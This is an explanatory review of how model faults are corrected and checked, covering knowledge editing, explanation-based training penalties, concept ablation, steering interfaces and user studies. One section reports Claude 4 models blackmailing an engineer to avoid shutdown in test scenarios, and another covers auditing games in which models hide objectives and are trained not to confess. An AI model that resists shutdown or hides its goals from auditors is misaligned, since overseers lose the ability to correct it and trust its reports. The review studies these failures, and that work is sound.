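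The effect varies more than the researchers' description of a total collapse suggests. For MEMIT, the share of negated prompts that produced the new answer ranged from 6% to 87% across four datasets. Unedited language models can also overlook "not" in an unfinished sentence, so the edits may not have caused some of these errors. But that doesn't explain the results of a second test, in which the researchers asked whether statements of the new facts were true or false. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer 93% of the time after MEMIT edits but judged only 37% of the statements correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

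### Realistic questions and repeated edits

Published success rates for editing are often near 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly. The edited model answered 38.5% of them correctly on average, with ROME reaching 58.5% and GRACE 1.2%. The same methods had scored around 96% on the usual tests.

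Much of the difference comes from *teacher forcing*. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes it, the tester gives the model the question and the correct answer, and the model predicts each token of that answer in a single run. If it gets the first token wrong, it still sees the correct one before predicting the second. The usual tests also ignore anything the model writes beyond the length of the correct answer.

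Yang and colleagues measured the effect of that cut-off alone on Llama-3-8B. After ROME edits, 95% of the answers were correct when the researchers cut them to the right length, but only 48% were correct when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. When asked about the end of April Fools' Day, one edited model began correctly with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". An instruction to answer briefly may prevent some of these errors, but chatbot users will see the whole reply.

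Errors also accumulate when people keep editing the same model. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) attributes this to small unintended changes adding up and later edits overwriting earlier ones. After 1,000 edits in a row, Yang and colleagues found an average success rate of 9.3% across three models. A restricted form of fine-tuning averaged 40.5%, while the other methods averaged about 3%. However, the fine-tuned models lost at least 80% of their correct answers to unrelated questions. GRACE preserved all the unrelated answers but made only about 2% of the corrections.

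The problem can start well before 1,000 edits. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy had dropped sharply by 50 edits, and for two fine-tuning methods it was almost zero by 250. With methods that change the model's weights, recent edits survived better than early ones, which suggests forgetting. WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory, did equally badly on recent and early edits, so its edits probably interfere with one another.

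Newer methods hold up better. *SUIT* (2025) preserved a model's general abilities much better than a strong earlier editor over 5,000 edits. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains a model on stories that put the new facts in context, which is closer to ordinary training than to changing one layer. When the researchers added the facts in five batches, accuracy on the earlier batches declined only modestly, and a test of general knowledge showed no damage.

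Someone who only needs a chatbot to use an updated fact can put the fact in the prompt or have the software look it up. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these alternatives may work better for answering questions than editing the weights, but did not test them.

### Marking the evidence a model should ignore

Many faults involve no wrong fact. With the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag, for example, a person looking at an explanation could see that it was using the wrong part of the picture. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez turned that judgement into a term in the training loss:

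L = Σₙ −log p(yₙ | xₙ) + λ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log p(k | xₙ))².

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct label yₙ of example xₙ a low probability. In the second term, Aₙ_d is 1 if a person has marked part d of the example as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a small change to that part would alter the sum of the model's log probabilities over all classes k. Training therefore penalises sensitivity to the marked parts, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The full loss also includes a standard penalty on large weights.

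Suppose a simple classifier scores a picture as

score = w₁ × shape + w₂ × tag,

where shape is 1 for a horse's shape and −1 for any other, and tag is 1 if there is a copyright tag and −1 if there isn't. Every horse in the training set has a tag, and no other picture does. The weights (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) all give every horse a score of 4 and every other picture a score of −4. The labels alone can't tell training which weights to choose.

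A person now marks the tag as irrelevant. A simplified version of the penalty, λw₂² with λ = 0.1, is 0 for the weights (4, 0), 0.4 for (2, 2) and 1.6 for (0, 4), so training produces (4, 0). A horse without a tag would score 4 with these weights, 0 with (2, 2) and −4 with (0, 4).

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty relied on the square and did badly on the test. Adding the penalty recovered most of the lost accuracy.

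Teso and Kersting (2019) built a repeated exchange around this kind of feedback in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*:

1. The software picks an unlabelled example, usually one the model is unsure about.
2. It shows the model's prediction along with an explanation, such as a picture with the most influential areas highlighted.
3. The person corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation isn't, they mark the areas that should not have mattered.
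4. The software retrains the model with this feedback and picks another example.

Teso and Kersting made several copies of the example instead of adding a penalty. They changed the marked area in each copy and kept the correct label. In a horse photograph, for example, the tag in the corner might be removed, replaced with a different tag or covered with random noise. This works with any kind of model because it changes only the training data.

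The procedure suits people who know the subject but not the model. Schramowski and colleagues (2020) used it with plant scientists, whose network identified diseased leaves partly from the background around them. After the scientists gave feedback, the network relied more on the leaf. A radiologist could likewise mark the letter "R" in X-ray images as irrelevant without knowing what an activation is.

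People can mark an area of an image that the model should not use, but the mark can't single out one feature within that area. If every horse in the training set is brown, covering the horse to hide its colour would also hide its shape. In *Interpretations Are Useful* (2020), Rieger and colleagues gave each training digit its own colour, and penalising individual pixels did not stop the network from relying on colour.

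A low penalty also doesn't prove that the model ignores the marked area. As with attribution scores, the slope can be zero even when removing the area would change the answer. Removing the tag from the picture and running the model again is a better test than looking at a new explanation.

### Changing the training examples

A person who knows about a misleading cue can also rebalance the data. Suppose 900 of 1,000 horse photographs have a tag, and so do 10 of 1,000 other photographs. A model that relied only on the tag would get 1,890 of the 2,000 right. If someone pastes the tag into another 890 of the non-horse photographs, the same rule would get only 1,000 right, no better than guessing, so the model has to learn another cue to do better. Instead of adding the cue to more pictures, Cao and colleagues removed pictures containing text from CLIP's training data.

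Labarta and colleagues describe SLIM, a tool that groups pictures by what a model attends to and uses people's feedback to filter and rebalance them. When the labels themselves are wrong, the examples need relabelling, as with the English prompts that developers had paired with Russian replies. Finding the bad examples is the hard part, and Huang and colleagues point to methods that trace a behaviour back to particular fine-tuning examples, so that developers can change how much the model learns from them.

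Sometimes the data can't be changed, or nobody knows which examples are responsible. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Casademunt and colleagues suppress an unwanted direction while they fine-tune the model. A person first picks the direction v, scaled to length one, by looking at the texts that activate it. During fine-tuning, the software replaces each activation h with

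h′ = h − (h·v)v.

Removing the direction v = (1, 0) from h = (3, 1) leaves (0, 1). Because the software removes anything along v during training, the model can't use v to fit the training examples and has to learn the task another way. After training, the software stops removing the direction, and the correction lasts.

A model fine-tuned to write insecure code can also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Casademunt and colleagues suppressed chosen directions in the model's internal representations during fine-tuning. This cut the harmful answers about tenfold, and the model still learned the coding task. The method depends on a person recognising the right directions, and the model still uses any that people miss.

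### Fixing the test without fixing the fault

More training can correct a model's behavior on a test but leave the same fault in other situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude 4 models, working as agents in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the main cause was safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and did not cover an AI acting on its own with tools.

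Researchers first tried the obvious correction, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI passed up the opportunity to do harm. The rate of harmful behaviour, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses in which the AI also discussed its values and the reasons for its choice. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

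This resembles feedback on explanations, but the training rewards a written reason instead of penalising a measured dependence. A model can state a good reason without having acted on it. Even so, the difference between 15% and 3% is large, and both sets of examples showed the right action.

The low rate was still misleading, because training on scenarios like the test had made the fault harder to detect without removing most of it. This training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way.

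A different set of examples, in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the AI has no chance to misbehave itself, generalised better. Training on only 3 million tokens of these examples matched the best result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on the audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of harmful behaviour was 19%.

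Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. Together, these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits survived later reinforcement learning. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about badly behaved AIs tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and that they did not carry over to more realistic tests. On those tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored similarly to models trained on documents about badly behaved ones.

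The two results may not conflict. The companies used different models and documents, and Anthropic's later training focused on avoiding harm, which probably helped preserve what the model had learned earlier. But neither result justifies assuming that a correction will survive whatever training comes next.

Anthropic was still not much more optimistic by December 2026. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. One of the team's aims is now to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues still consider it sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as one trick for getting around a safety rule.

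### Checking a correction

The practitioners whom Labarta and colleagues interviewed worried about ripple effects and about corrections that work for one picture but not for others. Someone can look for both problems by running the same cases before and after the change, with four checks:

1. **Held-out cases of the same fault.** Before correcting anything, set aside cases that differ from those used to make the correction. For a misleading sticky note, these could include printed words, other languages and unfamiliar objects. For an edited fact, they should include negated sentences and questions about its consequences.
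2. **Unrelated tasks.** Test things the correction should leave alone, including close neighbours of the fault. For the fixes that Chen and colleagues' AI agents found, for example, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports no loss of capabilities.
3. **A random direction.** Apply a change of the same size in a random direction. If this repairs as many cases, the chosen direction probably has no special connection to the fault. For corrective training, the equivalent is the same amount of training on unrelated examples.
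4. **A prompt.** Ask the model to avoid the fault and change nothing else. For an image classifier without a prompt, use a simple change to the input, such as blurring any text.

Suppose a company has 1,000 held-out cases, and its model shows the fault in 100 of them. The correction repairs 90 of the 100. It also breaks 2% of the other 900, which is 18 cases. The net gain is 90 − 18 = 72, so the model now gets 972 cases right instead of 900. In this invented example, the company also tries a random direction and a prompt:

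| Change | Faulty cases repaired | Good cases broken | Net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correction | 90 | 18 | 72 |
| Random direction | 12 | 20 | −8 |
| Prompt | 80 | 5 | 75 |

The random direction repairs few cases, which is good evidence that the chosen direction matters. The prompt repairs fewer faults than the correction but does slightly better overall. A difference of three cases is too small to decide between them, so the company might prefer the prompt because it is easier to undo. The company might still choose the correction if users can override the prompt.

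The net gain also depends on how common the fault is. If only 10 of the 1,000 cases showed it, the same correction would repair 9 and break about 20 of the other 990, leaving the model worse overall. At these rates, the correction helps only if the fault affects more than about 2.2% of cases. The company should estimate how often the fault occurs in actual use, because a test set built to expose the fault will contain it more often than actual use does.

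Counting cases treats every error as equally serious. If the 90 repaired cases are harmless moles and the 18 broken ones are missed melanomas, the correction is dangerous even though it repairs more cases than it breaks. A specialist should review each broken case.

Held-out cases give a fair test only if nobody has used them to improve the correction. If the company tries 50 versions and keeps the one that does best on its 1,000 cases, it needs new cases to measure how well that version works. It also has to repeat the checks whenever it trains the model again, since training can undo the correction or bring the side effects back.

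## Do experts find and fix faults better with these tools?

Experts can use these tools to correct a model's answer for a single picture, at least when the fault is easy to see. There is much less evidence that the tools help them find a fault nobody has pointed out. In two earlier experiments, many people who were shown explanations still failed to reject a faulty model. Several newer studies have no comparison group, so they show what people did with a tool but not how much it helped.

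### Two faults in CLIP

Labarta and colleagues watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers use SemanticLens, the web tool with the feature slider. Some knew explanation methods well, while others had never used one. Only one participant had tried activation steering before. Each session lasted about 40 minutes, and the participants thought aloud as they worked.

The first task was about words pasted onto images. In one of its two pictures, a small CLIP model classified a banana as a zebra because of the pasted text. The second task was about gender bias in a larger CLIP model, which classified a female doctor as a nurse and a female chief executive as a secretary. The tool showed the correct label next to each picture.

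In each task, participants could at first see the attribution scores and each feature's label and example images, but could not change anything. The researchers switched on the sliders once participants had started to form an explanation or had got stuck.

The sliders let users see how turning off a feature changes the model's prediction. For the doctor picture, Labarta and colleagues report that CLIP initially gave "nurse" 53% and "doctor" 42%. Turning off the "woman" feature changed these figures to 5% and 85%. A "stethoscope" feature had almost three times the attribution score of "woman", so the fault was not at the top of the list. The scores only measure influence, so a person has to judge that a stethoscope is a fair clue to a medical job and gender is not.

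All eight participants corrected both faults:

| | Pasted word | Gender bias |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the responsible feature | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The paper's own table gives 1.3 for the last figure, but its eight entries average 1.5, which is also the number in the text.

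More people corrected the predictions than identified the cause. One participant corrected the pasted-word fault on the fourth attempt by moving sliders and watching the result, without recognising either the fault or the feature behind it. Such trial and error is useful for exploring a model, but it makes a corrected answer poor evidence that the person understood the problem.

Seven participants suppressed features they suspected of causing the wrong answers. Only two tried strengthening the features they wanted, and one of them got the right answers by boosting features for bananas and cities. Boosting "banana" can outweigh the pasted word, but it doesn't reduce CLIP's response to that word, so a longer or clearer one might still cause a wrong answer. Labarta and colleagues suspect that the tool encourages suppression, because it ranks features by how much they contributed to the wrong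 answer.

The sliders also seem to have changed why people trusted the explanations. In the first phase, two participants expressed strong trust because the explanations looked plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. Five pointed out, without being asked, that their tests had limits. One doubted that the features were independent.

The slider multiplied a feature's strength for the picture on the screen, but only one participant understood this. Four thought they were adjusting the model's weights, and another thought they were fine-tuning the model. Someone with either belief will expect the correction to carry over to the next picture, but it applies only to the current one.

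### How much the eight successes prove

Both faults were visible in the pictures. A person who sees a banana with a word on it can guess the problem without any tool, and one participant asked for a case they "genuinely could not figure out" by themselves. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to faults that leave no visible sign, such as a reliance on texture.

Since everyone succeeded, the study can't show whether sliders work better than another tool. Practice may also explain part of the improvement, because the sliders always came after the attribution scores and the gender task always came second. Five participants needed fewer attempts on the second task, but two needed more.

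The test for success was lenient too. Participants knew the correct label and could keep moving sliders until it appeared. In the nurse example, a shift of six percentage points from "nurse" to "doctor" would have been enough to change the answer. Turning off "woman" caused a much larger shift, so that feature clearly mattered. But the study did not check how often turning off a random feature would also have changed the answer. It also included no pictures that CLIP had classified correctly for good reasons, so participants had no chance to report a fault where there was none.

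Most importantly, participants corrected individual predictions, not the model. Nobody tested whether turning off "woman" would improve predictions for other pictures of doctors or worsen them for pictures in which gender is relevant, as the checks on held-out cases require. One participant suggested adding a score for a change's effect on the whole model, so that users could weigh a local correction against any harm to other predictions. This would be a sensible addition, because the slider clearly shows the benefit of a change but not its side effects.

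### Popular tools and accurate results

*ConceptViz* (2025) describes a tool for exploring sparse autoencoder features in language models. A user types a concept, such as "plant", and the software finds features with matching labels and places them on a map. The user can then read excerpts that activate a feature, test new text, and turn the feature up or down while the model writes. In one demonstration, a feature labelled as referring to plants also activates strongly on an excerpt in which "plant" means a factory. The user therefore learns that the feature responds partly to the word itself, which the label does not mention.

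Twelve computer science students tested the tool. They first looked for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", then spent 20 minutes exploring a topic of their choice. They rated the tool highly, averaging between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5 on all ten questions. However, the study did not compare the tool with another, and it reports no success rate for the search. All the students already knew something about sparse autoencoders. The ratings therefore show that people with the right background enjoyed the tool and felt it helped them, but not that they reached correct conclusions.

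The results for DECODE suggest that experts can find a chart effective even if it doesn't show how accurate a classifier is. Kim and colleagues report that all three of their experts found one chart especially effective. It showed whether the classifier that extended their decisions to other features was becoming more stable, and one expert said that the classifier usually stabilised with more labelling. But its decisions were much less accurate than those the experts made by hand, so the classifier can become stable without becoming accurate.

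All three experts found it hardest to decide exactly why a label had failed. They also disliked having to choose a confidence threshold, which took effort without helping the diagnosis.

### Faults nobody has mentioned

In ordinary work, nobody tells an expert which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much not knowing the fault matters. They trained image classifiers on data in which one of three cues indicated a class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a classifier relied on a cue, they added the cue to pictures that the classifier had placed in other classes. They called the classifier faulty if more than 85% of the pictures switched to the class associated with the cue, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and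 class.

They then asked 200 people to judge classifiers of dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible misleading cues and told the other group nothing. They tested three kinds of explanation: heat maps of the important areas, importance scores for named concepts, and the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction. In a control condition, people saw only the predictions. The median ratings were:

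| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who had no warning.

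That conclusion is a little too strong. Without a warning, people rated the faulty model 3 if they had any kind of explanation and 4 if they had none, and the differences were statistically significant. But a 3 means they were undecided, not that they rejected the model. The influential training pictures also lowered the rating of the sound model to 3, so the pictures seem to have made people more doubtful in general.

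Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about specialists than about people in general.

Another reason to expect specialists to have trouble is that a heat map can highlight a tag only if the picture contains one. To catch the fault, an inspector has to pick a picture with a tag, ask about the class that goes with the tag, and notice the connection. Someone who doesn't suspect the tag has little reason to do this. Concept scores have the same problem, because someone has to put the tag on the list of concepts to test.

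Heat maps can also raise false alarms. The researchers compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. For pictures of tagged dogs and the type of heat map used in the user study, the average score was 0.76 for the faulty classifier and 0.73 for the sound one, so a person who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about which classifier they had.

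*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all, and proposes a way to measure this for any type of explanation. The measure scores explanation methods, so a good score doesn't show that a person would notice the cue.

A more practical response is to have software suggest the cues. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested this on classifiers of sound recordings. The researchers planted five misleading sounds in the training data, and the classifiers learned to rely on four of them. Without being told what to look for, the software clearly described three of those four, but it described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound". It raised no false alarms about classifiers that had not learned a shortcut. These results are encouraging, but real cues may be subtler than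 planted ones. A person would still have to decide whether a suggested cue is misleading or legitimate.

### Confident readers of misleading charts

Experts may also see a sign of trouble and explain it away. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model trained on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person had a high income. Each participant also had one of two popular tools that chart how much each piece of information affects a prediction.

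The exercise covered six common problems, most of which the researchers had built into the data. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the people with high incomes to 38, the average age, much as an analyst might fill in missing ages with the average. This made the predicted income jump at 38. Only four participants questioned the jump, although the researchers asked directly about age and income and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. Another participant looked at the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

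On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems. Ten of the 11 realised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, a problem that can be found without a chart. Only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three different names. Even so, the data scientists rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the names rearranged so that the least important information appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident in the model than the others were, but they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable and just as willing to put the model into use. About two-thirds of all respondents considered the model ready for use. Depending on the chart, only 2% to 6% could accurately describe what the scores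 on its axis meant.

People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about using the model. People also made fewer mistakes with charts of a model designed to be simple than with charts that explained a more complicated model after it was trained.

The models in this study worked on tabular data and were much simpler than CLIP or a chatbot, but there is little reason to think people read explanations of larger models more critically. A sparse autoencoder's labels look just as authoritative as a chart, and they are often wrong. Kaur (2024) also cites several studies in which practitioners and lay people misused such tools or trusted them too much.

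### Searching for a hidden objective

Audits test whether investigators can find a fault when they know very little about it. Karvonen and colleagues explain that in an *auditing game*, researchers usually train a model to have a behaviour that it hides. They then measure whether a tool helps an investigator discover the behaviour.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known auditing game with human investigators. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the system that rated its replies, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

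This suggests that access matters, although four teams is a very small sample. It does not show how much reading the model's activations helped, because the successful teams also had the training data. Marks and colleagues had trained the model partly on documents that described the behaviour, so a team could find a plain English description of it by searching the data.

A later benchmark, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), tests the tools separately, but with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of the human investigators. The researchers gave 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, to versions of Llama 3.3. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all. The agent could make ten guesses at the end of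 each investigation, and it succeeded if any was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it could only chat with the target model, and in 58% with the best tool. That tool used only the target's inputs and outputs, not its internal representations. A second model wrote a varied set of unfinished texts, and the target completed them without the usual chat format. The completions sometimes revealed things that the target had learned not to say as an assistant.

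Tools that used the model's activations helped less. They raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on average for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, but made little difference for models trained on example conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22%.

Part of the problem was how the agent used the tools. Some tools produced good clues when the researchers tested them separately, but didn't help the agent find the answer. The agent sometimes used a tool too little, could not tell useful output from noise, or failed to turn a clue into a hypothesis. Human experts or a newer AI model might do better. But the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they saw the jump at age 38 and did not follow it up.

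Karvonen and colleagues warn that these results also depend on how the researchers created the hidden behaviour. Training on documents makes a behaviour easier to find, so the tools may work less well on a fault that arose by accident than an audit of a model trained this way suggests.

### Whether being able to intervene helps

Sliders address one of the objections to explanations. A heat map that highlights a hospital tag in an X-ray doesn't show whether the model relies on the tag, but an expert can use a slider to turn off the feature for the tag and see whether the model's answer changes. If it doesn't, the highlight was probably a false alarm. Participants in the SemanticLens study used their sliders in much this way.

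These tools don't help experts decide which X-rays to examine. If an X-ray has no tag, the feature for tags is inactive, so its attribution score is zero and its slider has no effect. An expert who examined only X-rays without tags would find nothing wrong, just like the people with heat maps.

A list of features still has one advantage over concept scores because nobody has to think of the tag in advance. An expert who happens to open a tagged X-ray may see "hospital tag" in the list and become suspicious. The participants in the SemanticLens study could find the "woman" feature this way, but they were looking at wrong answers displayed beside the right ones. A model that relies on the tag may be correct on all the tagged X-rays, so no error would draw an expert's attention to them.

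*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested whether interventions improve real decisions. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten pictures as melanoma or a harmless growth. They had a second opinion from a concept bottleneck model with 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and could use a slider to correct its rating of any concept.

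The seven doctors who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, compared with 78.0% for the five who did not. With so few doctors, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The doctors also chose whether to use the sliders, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The doctors made 93 changes, and only 14 of them altered the model's answer. The changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept list, but the model's diagnoses did not improve accordingly. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighted the concepts differently than the doctors would have. A doctor can therefore correct every concept the model got wrong in a picture and still receive the wrong diagnosis. Fixing that would require changing how the model combines the concepts.

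Furby and colleagues also suggest that using the sliders helped doctors trust the model the right amount. The model was correct on 70% of the pictures. Doctors agreed with its first answer 66% of the time when they used the sliders and 82% of the time when they didn't. But doctors probably used the sliders when they already doubted the answer, which would produce this difference even if the sliders didn't affect trust.

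In a parallel study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a similar model. Those who used the sliders agreed with the model more often, but their choices were not significantly more accurate.

Interventions look more promising when they change the model instead of a single answer. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people looked at a model's inputs and predictions and chose concepts for it to stop using. After training, the researchers had changed which concepts appeared together, so some of the associations the model had learned no longer held. Removing the concepts people chose worked almost as well as fine-tuning the model, and better than removing concepts at random, which shows that people's judgement contributed something. Unlike the corrections in SemanticLens, these applied to every later picture.

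## What can people without technical training understand and control?

Huang and three colleagues classify eleven interfaces, of which only three are for lay users: TalkTuner, Neural Transparency, and a successor to Neural Transparency that updates during a conversation. Between them, the four had worked on all three lay tools. The eleven are examples, not a full survey, and at least two other prototypes let ordinary users steer a chatbot.

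Such tools might give people *understanding*, meaning they can say more accurately what a chatbot is doing or will do next. They might also give people *control*, meaning they can change the chatbot's replies in the way they want. Researchers often measure *trust* as well, usually by asking people how much they trust the chatbot. A person can have any of these without the others, such as by trusting a chatbot they misunderstand or understanding a fault they cannot correct.

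### Changing what a chatbot assumes about you

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, which is built around a Llama 2 chatbot with 13 billion parameters. A panel beside the chat shows the model's current estimate of the user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage.

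The estimates come from probes. To train the probes, the researchers had language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users, such as an older adult or someone with a college degree. They added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probes on the activation at the sentence's last token. On new synthetic conversations, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

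If the user clicks an arrow to fix the gender at "male", the software adds a direction to the activations in ten layers and the chatbot writes its reply again. This direction comes from a second set of probes, which the researchers trained on the activation at the end of the user's own message. To test the directions, they steered replies to 30 questions per attribute towards contrasting groups, such as adolescents and older adults, and asked GPT-4 to match each reply to its group. GPT-4 was right 93% to 100% of the time with the second set of probes and 80% to 93% with the first, although the first set was slightly better at reading the attributes.

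Nineteen people then tried three versions of the chatbot: a plain one, one with the panel, and one with the panel and its controls. They asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan while thinking aloud. After six turns of conversation, the model's estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Averaged over all turns, the estimates were less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%). The study explored how well participants understood the model only through comments and interviews.

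Even when the model's estimate of a user was wrong, it could explain a reply. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the model had classified him as female, although he had never mentioned his gender.

The controls also helped people find biases. Nearly half of the participants identified biased replies, often by changing a setting to see what would happen. One participant had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened it to eight days when he lowered the socioeconomic status setting. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. People could run the same test by typing a different gender into the prompt, but they would first have to suspect that gender made a difference.

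This does steer the model, since the replies change, but the control is coarse. Users can correct what the model has inferred about them, but they can't tell it to stop giving women worse answers. One woman who got better replies as a "man" was sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". The gender setting also has only male and female categories, because the researchers removed a non-binary category that the synthetic conversations confused with sexual orientation.

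Participants rated their wish to see the panel at 6.1 on a seven-point scale and their wish to use its controls at 6.0. Five said without being asked that they preferred the controls to writing a long prompt about themselves. Chen and colleagues did not compare the controls with such a prompt, so the study shows that people liked this way of steering but not whether it gave them better replies than a prompt would. Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven had concerns about privacy.

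Most participants had a background in science or technology, and nine of the 19 had doctorates. They do not represent the general public well, since people without that training may find a confidence percentage harder to interpret.

### Steering towards a preference

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) steer a chatbot directly towards a user's preferences, so someone who wants a cheap restaurant doesn't need to tell it their social class. One of their directions runs from budget to luxury, so the same question about dinner can produce a recommendation for an affordable chain or a Michelin-starred restaurant.

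Researchers built three ways to set the strength of the steering. With Select, people set it themselves. With Calibrate, they compare pairs of replies and the software works out a setting from their choices. With Learn, the software learns their preference during the conversation.

Calibrate lets people show what they want by choosing between two replies, so they don't have to decide what "60% luxury" means. This is appealing because the same strength can seem different to different people, as Diallo and colleagues found with emotions.

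Fourteen people used the chatbots. The steered replies matched their stated preferences better than replies from prompting alone, but the participants' ratings of satisfaction, perceived control and likelihood of use did not differ significantly. With so few people, the study could have missed a real difference. Still, the results suggest that replies can fit people's preferences better without making them feel much more in control. TalkTuner's users did report a greater sense of control, but nobody measured how well the replies met their needs.

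Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline was relatively weak. This matters because prompting beat every steering method on AxBench, where a language model wrote the prompts. Lay users may write worse prompts, which would leave more room for steering to help. But a chatbot could also offer the same three controls and turn the chosen setting into a written instruction, without changing the model's activations.

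Lay users find sparse autoencoder features harder to control than a few prepared preferences because there are so many features. *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* (2025) describes a prototype interface for adjusting them, built on Ember, Goodfire's service for changing the features of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Its designers argue that existing tools overwhelm people with choices about what to ask and which features to change. In their user tests, creating a persona for a particular purpose was the most valuable use for lay people, so the designers built the interface around that task.

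The prototype has simplified controls and lets people compare replies to see what the steering did. The comparison is sensible because only one of the eight experts who used SemanticLens understood what its slider changed. But a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single pair of replies may differ for reasons unrelated to the steering. A lay user is also less likely to notice a mislabeled feature. People's interest in building personas isn't evidence that they can build the ones they want.

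### Predicting what a chatbot will be like

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) studied people who design their own chatbots. They asked 80 adults to write a system prompt for an emotional support companion. Before chatting with it, each person predicted where the chatbot would fall on eight scales, such as unempathetic to empathetic and sycophantic to honest.

The software then showed 42 of them a "sunburst", a circular chart in which a longer wedge means a stronger trait. It calculated the wedge lengths by comparing the model's activation at the end of the system prompt with trait vectors. The other 38 saw only a list of the traits with definitions. Everyone could chat for ten minutes and go back to rewrite the prompt.

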